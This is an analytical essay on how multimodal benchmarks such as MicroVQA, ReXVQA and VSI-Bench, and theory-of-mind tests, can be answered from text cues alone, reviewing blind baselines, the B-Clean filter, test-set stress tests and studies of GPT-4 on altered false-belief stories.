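GPT-5.1's results on MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, show how much this matters. It got 456 right without the images, which is 43.8%, and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71%. But guessing among five options gives 20%. Subtracting that from both scores gives

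(43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20) ≈ 0.57

so GPT-5.1 kept about 57% of its accuracy above chance. The benchmark's makers, Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025), in *MicroVQA*, put random guessing at 22.0%, which lowers the share to 55%.

The study reports enough counts to repeat this calculation for three models on three benchmarks. MedXpertQA-MM has five-option medical questions, and MMMU-Pro has four-option questions from 30 academic subjects.

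| Benchmark | Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Raw share kept (%) | Share kept above chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
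| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |

The raw shares average 63% and the corrected ones 47%. The counts also conflict with one of the study's main claims, that every model got more right without the images than it gained from having them. Gemini 3 Pro got 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it also gained more from the images than it scored without them. The counts come from a later part of the study, so they may belong to separate runs.

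Even so, keeping nearly half of the above-chance accuracy without the images is a lot on tests of visual understanding. Some of it may come from legitimate medical or scientific reasoning, since many questions describe a case or an experiment in words. Some may come from memory. The prompts named the benchmark, and naming it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score without the images on the two benchmarks where Asadi and colleagues checked. They suspect that models learned the patterns of public benchmarks, and some of the test questions, from their training data.

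A high blind score also doesn't show that a model ignores the image when it has one. The three models in the table scored between 17 and 40 points higher with the images, so they were making some use of them. Asadi and colleagues explicitly don't claim that models never use images.

Training may give models little reason to use them, however. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model that reads images with the best possible model that ignores them. Under the standard training objective, the gap between their losses is

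H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty given both the question and the image. The difference, I(A; V | Q), is the information that only the image provides. If the question nearly settles the answer, this is close to zero, and a model loses almost nothing in training by ignoring the image. Training sets also seldom include missing or mismatched images with "I can't see it" as the right response. When Ahmed and colleagues added such examples, along with a separate stage that taught models to match images to questions, the rate of mirages fell from 45–88% to 3–18% across 15 training runs. However, the models then sometimes declined to answer when the image was fine.

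### A text-only model trained on ReXVQA

For ReXVQA, Asadi and colleagues built a tuned heuristic, which they call a "super-guesser". They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model that can't take images as input, on 100,000 questions from the benchmark's public training set, without the X-rays. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data was unlikely to include the questions.

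On held-out questions, the super-guesser beat all the frontier models in the comparison, including some more than a hundred times its size. It also beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The radiologists appear to be Pal and colleagues' three residents, who averaged 70.9%. If so, the super-guesser's score would be above about 78% if the 10% is relative, or 81% if it is in percentage points. The super-guesser also wrote explanations of what the X-rays showed, and the researchers couldn't distinguish some of them from the benchmark's own explanations.

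Asadi and colleagues don't identify the cues it had learned, but they may come from how Pal and colleagues made the questions. They had GPT-4o write the questions and answer options from radiologists' reports, without the X-rays. GPT-4o may have left patterns in the wording, as GPT-4 did in Proebsting and Poliak's inference data. Pal and colleagues had experts check samples of the questions for clinical accuracy and for agreement with the X-rays, but neither check would reveal a statistical pattern spread over thousands of questions, whereas a text-only baseline could have. In *NeuroQA*, Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier medical benchmarks, including ReXVQA, and found none that reported a text-only baseline alongside its overall accuracy.

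The comparison favored the super-guesser, which was trained on 100,000 questions in the benchmark's style. The residents answered questions on 200 cases and presumably had no such practice. This would be a serious objection if the aim were to show that a small language model is better at radiology than residents, but a tuned heuristic is supposed to be trained on questions like the benchmark's.

A solver with no X-rays also beats the residents on ReXVQA, so MedGemma's lead over them no longer supports the claim that it reads X-rays better than they do. It might still read them better, but ReXVQA can't show whether it does.

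The super-guesser's top rank shows that ReXVQA is a flawed test of vision. It is weaker evidence about the vision of frontier models, because the super-guesser is a separate model that was never able to see images. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Gary Marcus takes the rank as a sign that something is "deeply wrong", but the evidence about frontier models comes from their own runs without the images, and those results are less dramatic. The benchmark's flaw is already a problem for hospitals, because they use such rankings to choose between models, as The Decoder pointed out in its report on the study.

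### Telling the model that the image is missing

Researchers often run a blind test by telling the model that there is no image and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with silently leaving the image out. They gave GPT-5.1 the same questions, but told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and its reason.

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks Asadi and colleagues tried when they told it to guess instead of silently leaving out the image. On MMMU-Pro, it did better with the image silently missing in 23 of the 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. The questions contained the same information both times, so the score with the image silently missing can't simply measure how much a model can work out from the text. Asadi and colleagues propose that models reason cautiously from the obvious clues when told to guess, but also draw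 on subtler patterns when they behave as if they had an image.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The experiment used one model and one wording, and the instruction changed three things at once. It said the image was missing, invited a guess and asked for a reason. Any of these might have lowered the score. For example, a model could put in less effort when invited to guess. Testing each part separately would help distinguish the explanations.

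Later work also makes the line between the two conditions look less sharp. *Hearsay* (2026) describes models that noted in their reasoning that a medical image was missing and then made up a diagnosis anyway. In the condition where the patient's described demographics affected the diagnoses most, 66% of Claude's invented diagnoses came after it had noted that the image was missing. Ben-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for the causes of mirages in models' internal activations. They distinguish between answers based on cues in the text and answers based on a false internal image, and argue that cleaning up a benchmark's text can prevent only the first kind.

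Whatever the explanation, a blind test that asks for a guess can make a benchmark look safer than it is. Silently removing the image can do the same, because a model that notices the gap and declines to answer gets no credit, even if it could have guessed correctly. Ahmed and colleagues' retrained models would probably have very low blind scores for this reason, as would any assistant that declines when the image is missing. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest blind score and the highest ordinary score on all three benchmarks in the table, which could mean that it relied least on the text or that it declined most often. It is safer to run both versions and treat the higher score as a lower bound on how well the questions can be answered from the text alone. A separately trained solver such as the super-guesser avoids the problem of declined answers, because it has learned to answer every question.

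### Removing the questions that models answer blind

Two of the benchmarks in the table had already been revised to make them harder to answer without the images. MMMU-Pro removed questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 still scored 47.9% without the images. When Burgess and colleagues first turned their experts' questions into multiple-choice items, GPT-4o scored 93% without the images. They then had language models find the clues that gave away the answers and rewrite the items until GPT-4o scored about 46% with the images, but GPT-5.1 now scores nearly that without them.

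Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean, which researchers apply separately to each group of models they want to compare. Every model first answers the benchmark questions without images. The researchers drop any question that at least one model got right, then test all the models on the remaining questions with the images. An optional step, which the study didn't use, also drops questions that a trained text-only model can answer.

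With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, B-Clean removed 77.0% of MicroVQA, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% of MMMU-Pro. These figures sound like the share of questions that don't need an image, but luck accounts for much of them. A random guesser misses a five-option question with probability 0.8, so the chance that at least one of three independent guessers gets it right is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

Three models guessing at random would therefore remove 49% of the questions in a five-option benchmark and 58% in a four-option one. For MicroVQA, they would remove about 53%, using Burgess and colleagues' figure for chance. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule with five models to their own questions from ten domains and flagged 46.1%. They warn against reading this as the share that text alone can answer, because one lucky guess is enough to flag a question and each extra model makes a lucky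 guess more likely.

The three models also succeeded on surprisingly different MicroVQA questions. If their blind successes had been statistically independent, given each model's blind score, about 219 questions would have survived, and 240 did. If the models had all exploited the same flawed questions, their successes would have overlapped more and many more questions would have survived. On the other two benchmarks, the overlap was clearly greater than independence predicts, so shared cues are more likely there.

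Cleaning can also lower a model's score by itself, because each model is then tested only on questions it has already got wrong once, and it may tend to repeat its mistakes. Burgess and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when they used GPT-4o to help rewrite their questions. GPT-4o lost 41% of its accuracy on the rewritten questions, while o1, which hadn't been used in the rewriting, lost 35%.

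| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1, before → after (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before → after (%) | Gemini 3 Pro, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

On the cleaned MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing, even though it had the images. Reading images poorly would only lower a model's score to chance, so the below-chance score suggests that GPT-5.1 was repeating some of its earlier wrong answers.

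The images helped GPT-5.1 considerably on MicroVQA, raising its total over the whole benchmark from 456 right answers to about 641, a gain of 185. Only 37 of its right answers were on questions that B-Clean kept. The other 148 in the gain came from questions that the filter removed, and with them went four-fifths of the evidence that GPT-5.1 was using the images.

The MMMU-Pro result goes against the study's headline. All three models had failed the 428 remaining questions without images, but they got 67–73% of them right with images. Guessing again on four-option questions can't produce scores that high, so this is good evidence that the models were getting the answers from the images.

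Asadi and colleagues emphasise that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both times, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the models that swapped, with one replacing the other in second place. After cleaning, the two were about ten questions apart on MedXpertQA-MM and five on MMMU-Pro, too close to rank them with any confidence.

The study acknowledges several of these limits. B-Clean may leave in some compromised questions, and the cleaned scores aren't absolute measures and shouldn't be compared with those of models that weren't part of the cleaning. It also says that a high removal rate doesn't necessarily mean a benchmark is poor. But it doesn't separate the effect of selection from the effect of removing shortcuts. Choosing the questions with a different group of models from the one being compared would reduce this problem, and removing the same number of questions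 at random would provide a control.

### Benchmarks built with a text-only baseline

Visual questions can be written so that blind scores are low. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested models on four new versions of existing visual questions, one of them written directly from the image. Without the images, six open-weight models got about 1–9% right. Scores with the images still matter, because a low blind score is little evidence of what a model can see. On the version written from the image, Qwen3.5-9B got 42.0% with the image, but Phi-4 Multimodal got only 10.0%.

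NeuroQA, Abbasi and colleagues' benchmark of 56,953 questions on three-dimensional brain scans, had a text-only baseline from the start. Mohammad Asadi and Ehsan Adeli worked on both NeuroQA and the Mirage study. In the first pool of questions, a solver could score over 80% from the text alone. The team dropped questions with a nearly constant answer, balanced "yes" and "no" answers, and spread the right answers evenly over the option letters. This lowered text-only accuracy to 44.6%, compared with 39.5% for chance. Reporting both figures avoids the problem with raw ratios.

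On NeuroQA's public test, giving the most common answer to each type of question scores 49.4%. The best model that hadn't trained on the benchmark scored 47.5% with the scans, so its score is no evidence that it can read them. But two clinicians, who can certainly read brain scans, scored 46.7% and 51.1% on 100 of the questions after viewing the scans. Some answers come from software measurements or patient records, which a person can't recover by looking at a scan. A model could likewise understand a scan quite well and still not beat the baseline.

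## Video questions answered by a blind model fitted to the test set

Asadi and colleagues could train their text-only radiology model because ReXVQA comes with a large public training set. Many benchmarks have only test questions. For these, *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes training on the test set itself. A company that did this to get a high score would be cheating, but a benchmark's makers can do it to find out what a solver could learn from the wording of their questions.

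This New York University team's main example is VSI-Bench, which tests whether AI systems understand space from videos of indoor rooms. Its questions include how many chairs a room contains, how long an object is, and which object is nearest to the stove. A program produced most of the questions by filling in templates with measurements from 3D scans. The team also examined CV-Bench, which has multiple-choice questions about counting, position and distance in single images.

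### Fitting the blind model

In the test-set stress test, the researchers split the questions into k parts (five in the paper's first version). They train Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model, on the questions and correct answers from four parts, without the videos, and then have it answer the questions in the fifth. They repeat this with each part held out in turn, starting from the original model each time, so every question gets an answer from a copy of the model that wasn't trained on it.

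The share of these held-out answers that are right gives a score for the whole benchmark. Each question also gets a bias score, written s(x). In the first version, this is the probability that the fitted model gave to the right answer:

s(x) = P(right answer to x | text of x, model fitted without x's part)

A score near 1 means that someone familiar with the rest of the test could answer the question without the video.

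Holding out questions matters because a model can memorise the ones it trains on, and could then score 100% on them even if the benchmark were flawless. To do well on held-out questions, it has to learn something that carries over to them. Some of what carries over may still be of no use to an ordinary test-taker. For example, if two questions about the same room fall into different parts, an unusual pair of objects could identify the room, and the answer to one question could help with the other. Keeping each room's questions in the same part would prevent this.

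The held-out score also includes what the model knew beforehand, such as the usual length of a bed. Brown and colleagues therefore subtract the score that the same model gets without the videos before any fitting:

gain = held-out score after fitting − blind score before fitting

The gain was 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench.

These figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper. The first version, from November 2025, used Qwen2.5-7B and reported gains of 31.4 and 33.3 points on the same benchmarks, so the gain must depend heavily on the model and the set-up. In that version, the unfitted model scored 25.0% on VSI-Bench, while always giving the most common answer to each type of question scores 34.0%. About nine points of the 31.4-point gain therefore only brought the model up to that baseline.

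### Counts of two and dishwashers of 90 centimetres

One obvious pattern is that the answer to 53% of VSI-Bench's counting questions was "2", according to *ReVSI* (2026), which rebuilt the benchmark. VSI-Bench's makers had left out objects that appear only once, to avoid trivial questions, and most objects that appear more than once in a room appear exactly twice.

A solver that always answers "2" scores 62% on these questions. Nine of those points come from partial credit. VSI-Bench checks a numerical answer against ten limits on the relative error, from 50% down to 5%, and gives a tenth of the credit for each limit that the error stays under. An answer of 2 when the truth is 3 is off by 33%, which is under four of the limits, so it earns 40% credit. When the truth is 4, the error is exactly 50% and the answer earns nothing. About 23% of the correct answers must therefore be "3", since 0.4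 × 23 ≈ 9. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were given the videos, scored lower than this solver, at 57.1% and 45.3%.

CV-Bench has similar patterns. For example, books were the closer object in 60 of 64 questions. A solver that had learned this pattern could pick the books each time without the picture.

To find such patterns systematically, Brown and colleagues built a second blind solver, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It uses features that the researchers designed by hand, rather than reading the questions as a language model does. For a counting question, these features include the kind of object and the average right answer for that object. For a question about which object is nearest, they include how often each object offered as an answer has been the right one. The researchers computed these figures from the training parts alone, so that the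 answer to a held-out question didn't leak into that question's features.

A random forest is less flexible than a language model, but it is fast and easier to interpret. On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, it scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most common answer. One feature, the average size of that kind of object, accounted for 96.8% of the total feature importance, so the forest was in effect using a table of typical sizes. This worked well for dishwashers (mean 90.4 cm, standard deviation 3.4 cm) and badly for ceiling lights (mean 71.8 cm, standard deviation 55.8 cm).

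In the first version, the forest did slightly better than the fitted language model on CV-Bench (75.5% against 73.4%) and much worse on VSI-Bench (43.5% against 56.4%). Anyone who ran only one of them would have underestimated how exploitable one of the benchmarks was, so each score is only a lower bound on exploitability. The forest also depends on someone thinking of the right features, which is much harder when people write the questions individually.

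### Knowledge-based and statistical shortcuts

MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, gave a different result. Fitting Qwen2-7B to it improved the model's score very little, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the pictures. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mainly from knowledge models acquire in their original training rather than from patterns in the test.

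They distinguish two kinds of shortcut. A model can use a knowledge-based shortcut on the first question it sees, because it has already learned the relevant facts. It has to learn a statistical shortcut, such as answering "2", from other questions in the test or from data made the same way. Rebalancing the answers can remove a statistical shortcut, but it doesn't fix a chemistry question whose text contains everything a chemist needs to answer it.

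The distinction is useful, but a small gain is only indirect evidence for the knowledge explanation. Subtracting the unfitted score removes the effect of everything the model had already learned, including tricks from other exams and memorised answers. MMMU also covers many subjects, so a small model may see too few examples of any one pattern to learn it. The first version of the paper reported a gain of 8.6 points on MMMU and took this as confirmation that the test had exploitable patterns. The current version reports a smaller gain and interprets it in nearly the opposite way.

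A cue can also belong to both kinds. The forest learned the size of a dishwasher from the other questions, but most language models could already give it, as could most people. Using that knowledge to estimate the size of a dishwasher in a video is sensible, but it becomes a problem when researchers take the answer as evidence that a model measured the dishwasher from the video.

### Models that learned the patterns elsewhere

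A model being tested normally hasn't seen the test's correct answers, whereas the fitted model has seen most of them. But models can learn the same patterns from training data that resembles the test.

Brown and colleagues demonstrated this with LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that does take video. They used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other rooms from the same collections of scans. Training on these questions raised the model's VSI-Bench score from 36.7% to 57.1% with the videos, and almost as much without them, from 25.9% to 44.7%. The higher score with video therefore doesn't, on its own, show that the model became much better at spatial reasoning. The model can't simply have memorised the answers, because the training questions were about different rooms.

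This doesn't show what the model does when it has the video, since it might have learned both the patterns and some spatial reasoning. *ReVSI* tested other models in a way that separates the two. For 997 counting questions, it removed every frame showing the object in question and kept frames showing the rest of the room, so the right answer was always zero. A model that counts what it sees should answer zero, while one that relies on what rooms usually contain should give some other number.

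People got all of these questions right, GPT-5.2 got 74.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 62.3%. Six models trained specifically for spatial tasks got between 0% and 8.1%. That training seems to have caused much of their low scores, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model for two of the six, got 55.8%. InternVL3.5-38B, which had no such training, consistently answered "2" when the video was completely black.

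This is strong evidence that these models can give a count without visual support for it, but weaker evidence that they ignore the video when the object is there. *ReVSI* notes that most of the specialised models were trained on data built the same way as VSI-Bench. If that data never included a count of zero, a model may have learned that zero isn't an acceptable answer.

Other results also suggest that the specialised models have learned something narrow. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) reports that two of them, SpaceR-7B and VILASR-7B, gained 14.2% and 12.7% on VSI-Bench, but that such training lowered scores on three other spatial benchmarks by as much as 7.7%. Better general spatial reasoning should have raised those scores too, although specialised training can also weaken a model's other skills.

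### Removing the predictable questions

Brown and colleagues use the bias scores to repair a benchmark. They remove a small batch of the highest-scoring questions, refit the blind solver to the rest, and compute new scores. They repeat this until they have removed a set maximum number of questions or no remaining question scores above a set threshold. Refitting is needed because each removal can create new cues, as Gururangan and colleagues had warned.

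The method is based on adversarial filtering, which Zellers and colleagues introduced in 2018. That technique required dataset makers to generate many candidate wrong answers and retrain a model in every round. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, a version that needs less computation. The researchers trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of their 53,000 items, discarded those 6,000, and used the model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers. AFLite then trains simple classifiers on random portions of these lists and has them predict the answers for the rest. It removes the items the classifiers most often get right and repeats the process.

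Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to SNLI, where hypothesis-only classifiers had done well. The filter cut the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Lack of data could explain only about four of those 30 points, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when Le Bras and colleagues trained it on 92,000 items chosen at random.

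They also tested whether the filter had removed shortcuts or just easy items. On the HANS items where the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise and the heuristic gives the wrong answer, RoBERTa scored 28.2% after training on all of SNLI, 19.6% after training on a random third, and 46.3% after training on a filtered third. The model trained on filtered data gave the heuristic's wrong answer less often, so the filter must have removed some of the examples that taught the heuristic.

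AFLite probably removed some genuinely easy items along with the biased ones. Human accuracy was 77.8% on the filtered SNLI, down from 88.1%. AFLite can't easily distinguish easy items from biased ones because its classifiers use a representation of the whole item, including the premise. A baseline should lack the target mechanism, but these classifiers don't. A text-only solver for video questions does lack it, so a high bias score is easier to interpret.

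The pilot repair of VSI-Bench removed 54% of the questions (the paper's first version reported 31%). Brown and colleagues released the remaining questions as VSI-Bench-Debiased and tested LLaVA-Video-7B on them before and after its training on 10,000 generated questions.

| Test | Model | With video (%) | Without video (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
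| VSI-Bench | after training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | before training | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | after training | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

For the trained model, the gap between the scores with and without video widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When Brown and colleagues removed the same share of questions at random, the gap didn't change, so the widening came from which questions they removed, not from the smaller test. B-Clean, Asadi and colleagues' filter, lacked this control. Brown and colleagues also avoid another of B-Clean's problems by choosing the questions with a different solver from the one they then tested.

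The repair is only partial. The trained model still scores 32.0% without the videos, well above the 20.3% it scored before training, so it can still use some of what it learned blind. The removed questions weren't worthless either. If the overall scores are treated as simple averages over questions, the video's benefit on the removed ones was about

(12.4 − 0.46 × 16.7) / 0.54 ≈ 8.7 points

compared with 16.7 on those that remain. VSI-Bench actually averages over types of question, so this is only approximate, but the pruning clearly discarded some evidence of vision along with the shortcuts.

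Other researchers now use the pruned test to defend their results. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) presents two models that scored 62.7% and 63.3% on VSI-Bench and 56.4% and 57.0% on VSI-Bench-Debiased, and takes the small drop of 6.3 points as a sign of real spatial understanding. But LLaVA-Video-7B's score with video also fell by only 8.4 points, and that model had plainly learned the patterns. Scores without the videos would be better evidence about the two models than the size of the drop.

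Pruning also changes what the test covers, so scores on the original and pruned versions aren't directly comparable. With fewer dishwashers and beds, the size questions concentrate on objects whose sizes vary, which is better for testing vision but less like an ordinary room. Pruning can't correct wrong answers, and it may even increase their share of the test. *ReVSI* reports physically implausible heights for some doors and windows in VSI-Bench. A blind solver would do badly on a question with such an answer, so the question would get a low bias score and stay in the test.

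For its own test, the team measured the objects again and wrote new questions. They dropped objects with nearly fixed sizes, looked for unusual examples of others, and brought back some objects that appear only once. On the new counting questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 45.3% to 60.1%, while that of Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, fell from 74.0% to 46.9%. The specialised models' gains shrank by very different amounts. VST-7B's lead over its starting model fell from 32.6 points on VSI-Bench to 13.8 on the new test, while VLM3R-7B's fell only from 24.6 to 19.3. Always giving the most common count still scores 52.2% on the new counting questions, more than any of the open models scored with the videos.

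## False-belief tests and theory of mind in language models

Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. They often test it in children with a false-belief task. In one version, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. The question is where John will look for the cat when he comes home.

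John will look for the cat in the basket, because he believes it is there. A child who answers with the cat's actual location will say the box, so the right answer seems to require keeping John's belief separate from the truth.

A language model could answer "basket" without representing what John believes. Psychologists have used tasks like this since the early 1980s, so a model's training data probably includes many of them, and the model may have memorised the plot in which the returning character looks in the wrong place. It might rely on word associations, since John appears in the same sentence as the basket, while Mark appears with the box. Or it might record where the cat was whenever someone left the room and look up the entry for John. Such a record is hard to distinguish from real belief tracking, because what people believe depends largely on what they were there to see.

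### Kosinski's stories and controls

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning to predict text. In the first version of the paper, from February 2023, GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks. But every story in that version involved a false belief, so a model could do well by assuming the character was always wrong. After criticism from reviewers and other researchers, Kosinski revised the stories and added controls.

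Half of his 40 tasks are about moved objects, like the cat, and half are about misleading labels. In one of these, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label without looking inside. The model then has to complete a sentence in which she phones a friend to say she has found a bag full of something, and the right answer is "chocolate".

Each task also has three control stories in which Sam should be right about the bag, because she looks inside, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what it contains. Kosinski then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories to make four more. After each of the eight, the model had to complete one sentence about what was really in the bag and another about what Sam believed. It solved the task only if it got all 16 right. Guessing at random between the two foods would achieve that about once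 in 65,536 attempts.

Davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 60% with the revised stories, and to 20% with the controls. GPT-4's fell only from 95% to 75%, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies, which typically used more lenient scoring.

A solver that always repeated the label would be right about Sam's belief in four of the eight stories and would solve no tasks, so GPT-4 must have used a better method. But a solver would pass all eight if it repeated the label except when Sam looks inside or someone tells her what is there. A person might follow that rule because it makes sense of what Sam knows, while a model might follow it by picking up on phrases such as "looks inside". Kosinski thought it unlikely that superficial patterns could produce the right answers across all eight stories, but he compared GPT-4 with children and other language models, not with a tuned heuristic,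 so his result doesn't show how well one would do.

### Small changes that reverse the answer

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded to the first version of Kosinski's paper by testing GPT-3.5 on eight altered stories. In one, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and the right answer changes from chocolate to popcorn. GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to Sam believing the bag was full of chocolate. It gave chocolate 98% when the story said Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In a version of the cat story, it gave a 99% probability to Mark thinking the cat was in the basket, although Mark had moved it to the box.

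The result was less clear when the sentence to complete was about what Sam loves eating. GPT-3.5 then preferred popcorn for the transparent bag, by 58% to 36%. Ullman first reported that it preferred chocolate here too, but later traced this to an extra space in his prompt. A single response is poor evidence for or against theory of mind if an extra space can change it.

Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average. A machine that answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but can't do 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, too few to show how often the model would fail, and that GPT-3.5 might not understand what "transparent" means.

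Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, applied Ullman's alterations to Kosinski's 40 original stories. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the unaltered stories about moved objects. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the objects sat on top of the containers, where a returning character could see them. The older davinci-002 scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these two alterations.

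The sets were small, with 73 items across five categories, but chance can't explain the zeros, because guessing between two places would score about 50%. GPT-4 consistently gave the answer that would have been right in the standard story, much as BERT gave the word-overlap heuristic's answer on HANS.

Shapira and colleagues suggest one reason this might happen even without a memorised plot. People seldom mention details that don't matter, and developers train chatbots to be cooperative. A model may therefore treat the label as important because the story mentions it, even when Sam can see through the bag.

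### A shortcut, or an ability that is easily disrupted

A model that fails on altered stories may never have tracked beliefs, or it may be able to track them but miss some other step. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the missing step. They took 14 stories about transparent containers with misleading labels, added a few words at a time, and ran each version 20 times.

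| What the story adds | GPT-4's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| nothing | 20.4 |
| anyone can see inside the container | 20.4 |
| after reading the label, she looks at the container | 40.4 |
| she looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27.1 |
| she looks at it and visualises what is inside | 55.7 |
| she looks at it and recognises what is inside | 89.6 |

Explaining that anyone could see inside made no difference, so GPT-4's errors probably didn't come from misunderstanding "transparent". It did well only when the story said that the character recognised the contents. GPT-3.5 improved too, but only from 22% to 54%. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did more than match patterns, but failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what it holds. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, go further and attribute many of the errors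 to gaps in models' knowledge of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs.

This seems too generous. Working out what people know from what they can see is a central part of theory of mind, and the added sentence does that step for the model, which nearly gives away the answer. Still, a model that only repeated the label would have kept repeating it, so the result rules out the simplest shortcut.

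The two readings also predict different mistakes. If unusual stories disrupt an ability, the errors should be scattered, whereas a model using a shortcut learned from standard stories should keep giving the standard answer. GPT-4's scores of 0% and 20% look like the result of a shortcut, but its recovery to 90% seems to fit a disrupted ability better. Perhaps GPT-4 could use what a character knew when the story stated it, but otherwise gave the answer from the standard story.

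Extra training may have strengthened that habit. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang et al., 2025), a letter responding to Kosinski, suggests that developers have probably trained newer models on theory-of-mind tasks. It predicts that such training would make models infer false beliefs whenever a story resembles the task. That would be consistent with GPT-4 doing worse than davinci-002 on the altered stories, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI hasn't published the training data.

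Good scores need the same scrutiny. In 2024, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people on a range of tests, including one on recognising a faux pas, in which a speaker says something awkward without realising it. Meta's LLaMA2 did better than people on that test. Follow-up tests suggested that its score may have come from a bias towards answering that characters didn't know things, which is the correct answer in a faux pas, rather than from better understanding. GPT-4 did badly on the same test, apparently because it avoided committing to a conclusion even though it could make the inference.

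### Training on the answers alone

More recent benchmarks use longer stories and nested beliefs, such as where Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model has to reason explicitly about beliefs to do well on these benchmarks. They trained small versions of the open model Qwen2.5 on 3,200 questions in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering and was rewarded for a correct answer in the right format. With supervised fine-tuning, it learned to give the correct answer directly.

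Supervised fine-tuning did at least as well as reinforcement learning in most comparisons. On Hi-ToM, a benchmark of nested beliefs, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.2% before training, 83.3% after reinforcement learning and 87.3% after supervised fine-tuning. The training questions had at most three levels of belief, but on questions with four levels it scored 82.8% after reinforcement learning and 94.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The half-billion-parameter version scored 88.2% on the four-level questions after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 46.2% for GPT-4o, a far larger model without this training.

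Reinforcement learning didn't reliably produce reasoning about beliefs either. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's Hi-ToM accuracy rose from 40.7% to 79.2%, while its responses became 88% shorter and often repeated the final answer instead of reasoning. One of the 7-billion-parameter models did write coherent accounts of who knew what, and these helped GPT-4o-mini answer the same questions, even with the concluding sentence removed.

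The benchmarks clearly don't require written reasoning about beliefs, but the fine-tuned models may still have been tracking beliefs without writing them down. These models can't serve as a baseline, because nobody knows whether they lack the mechanism being tested.

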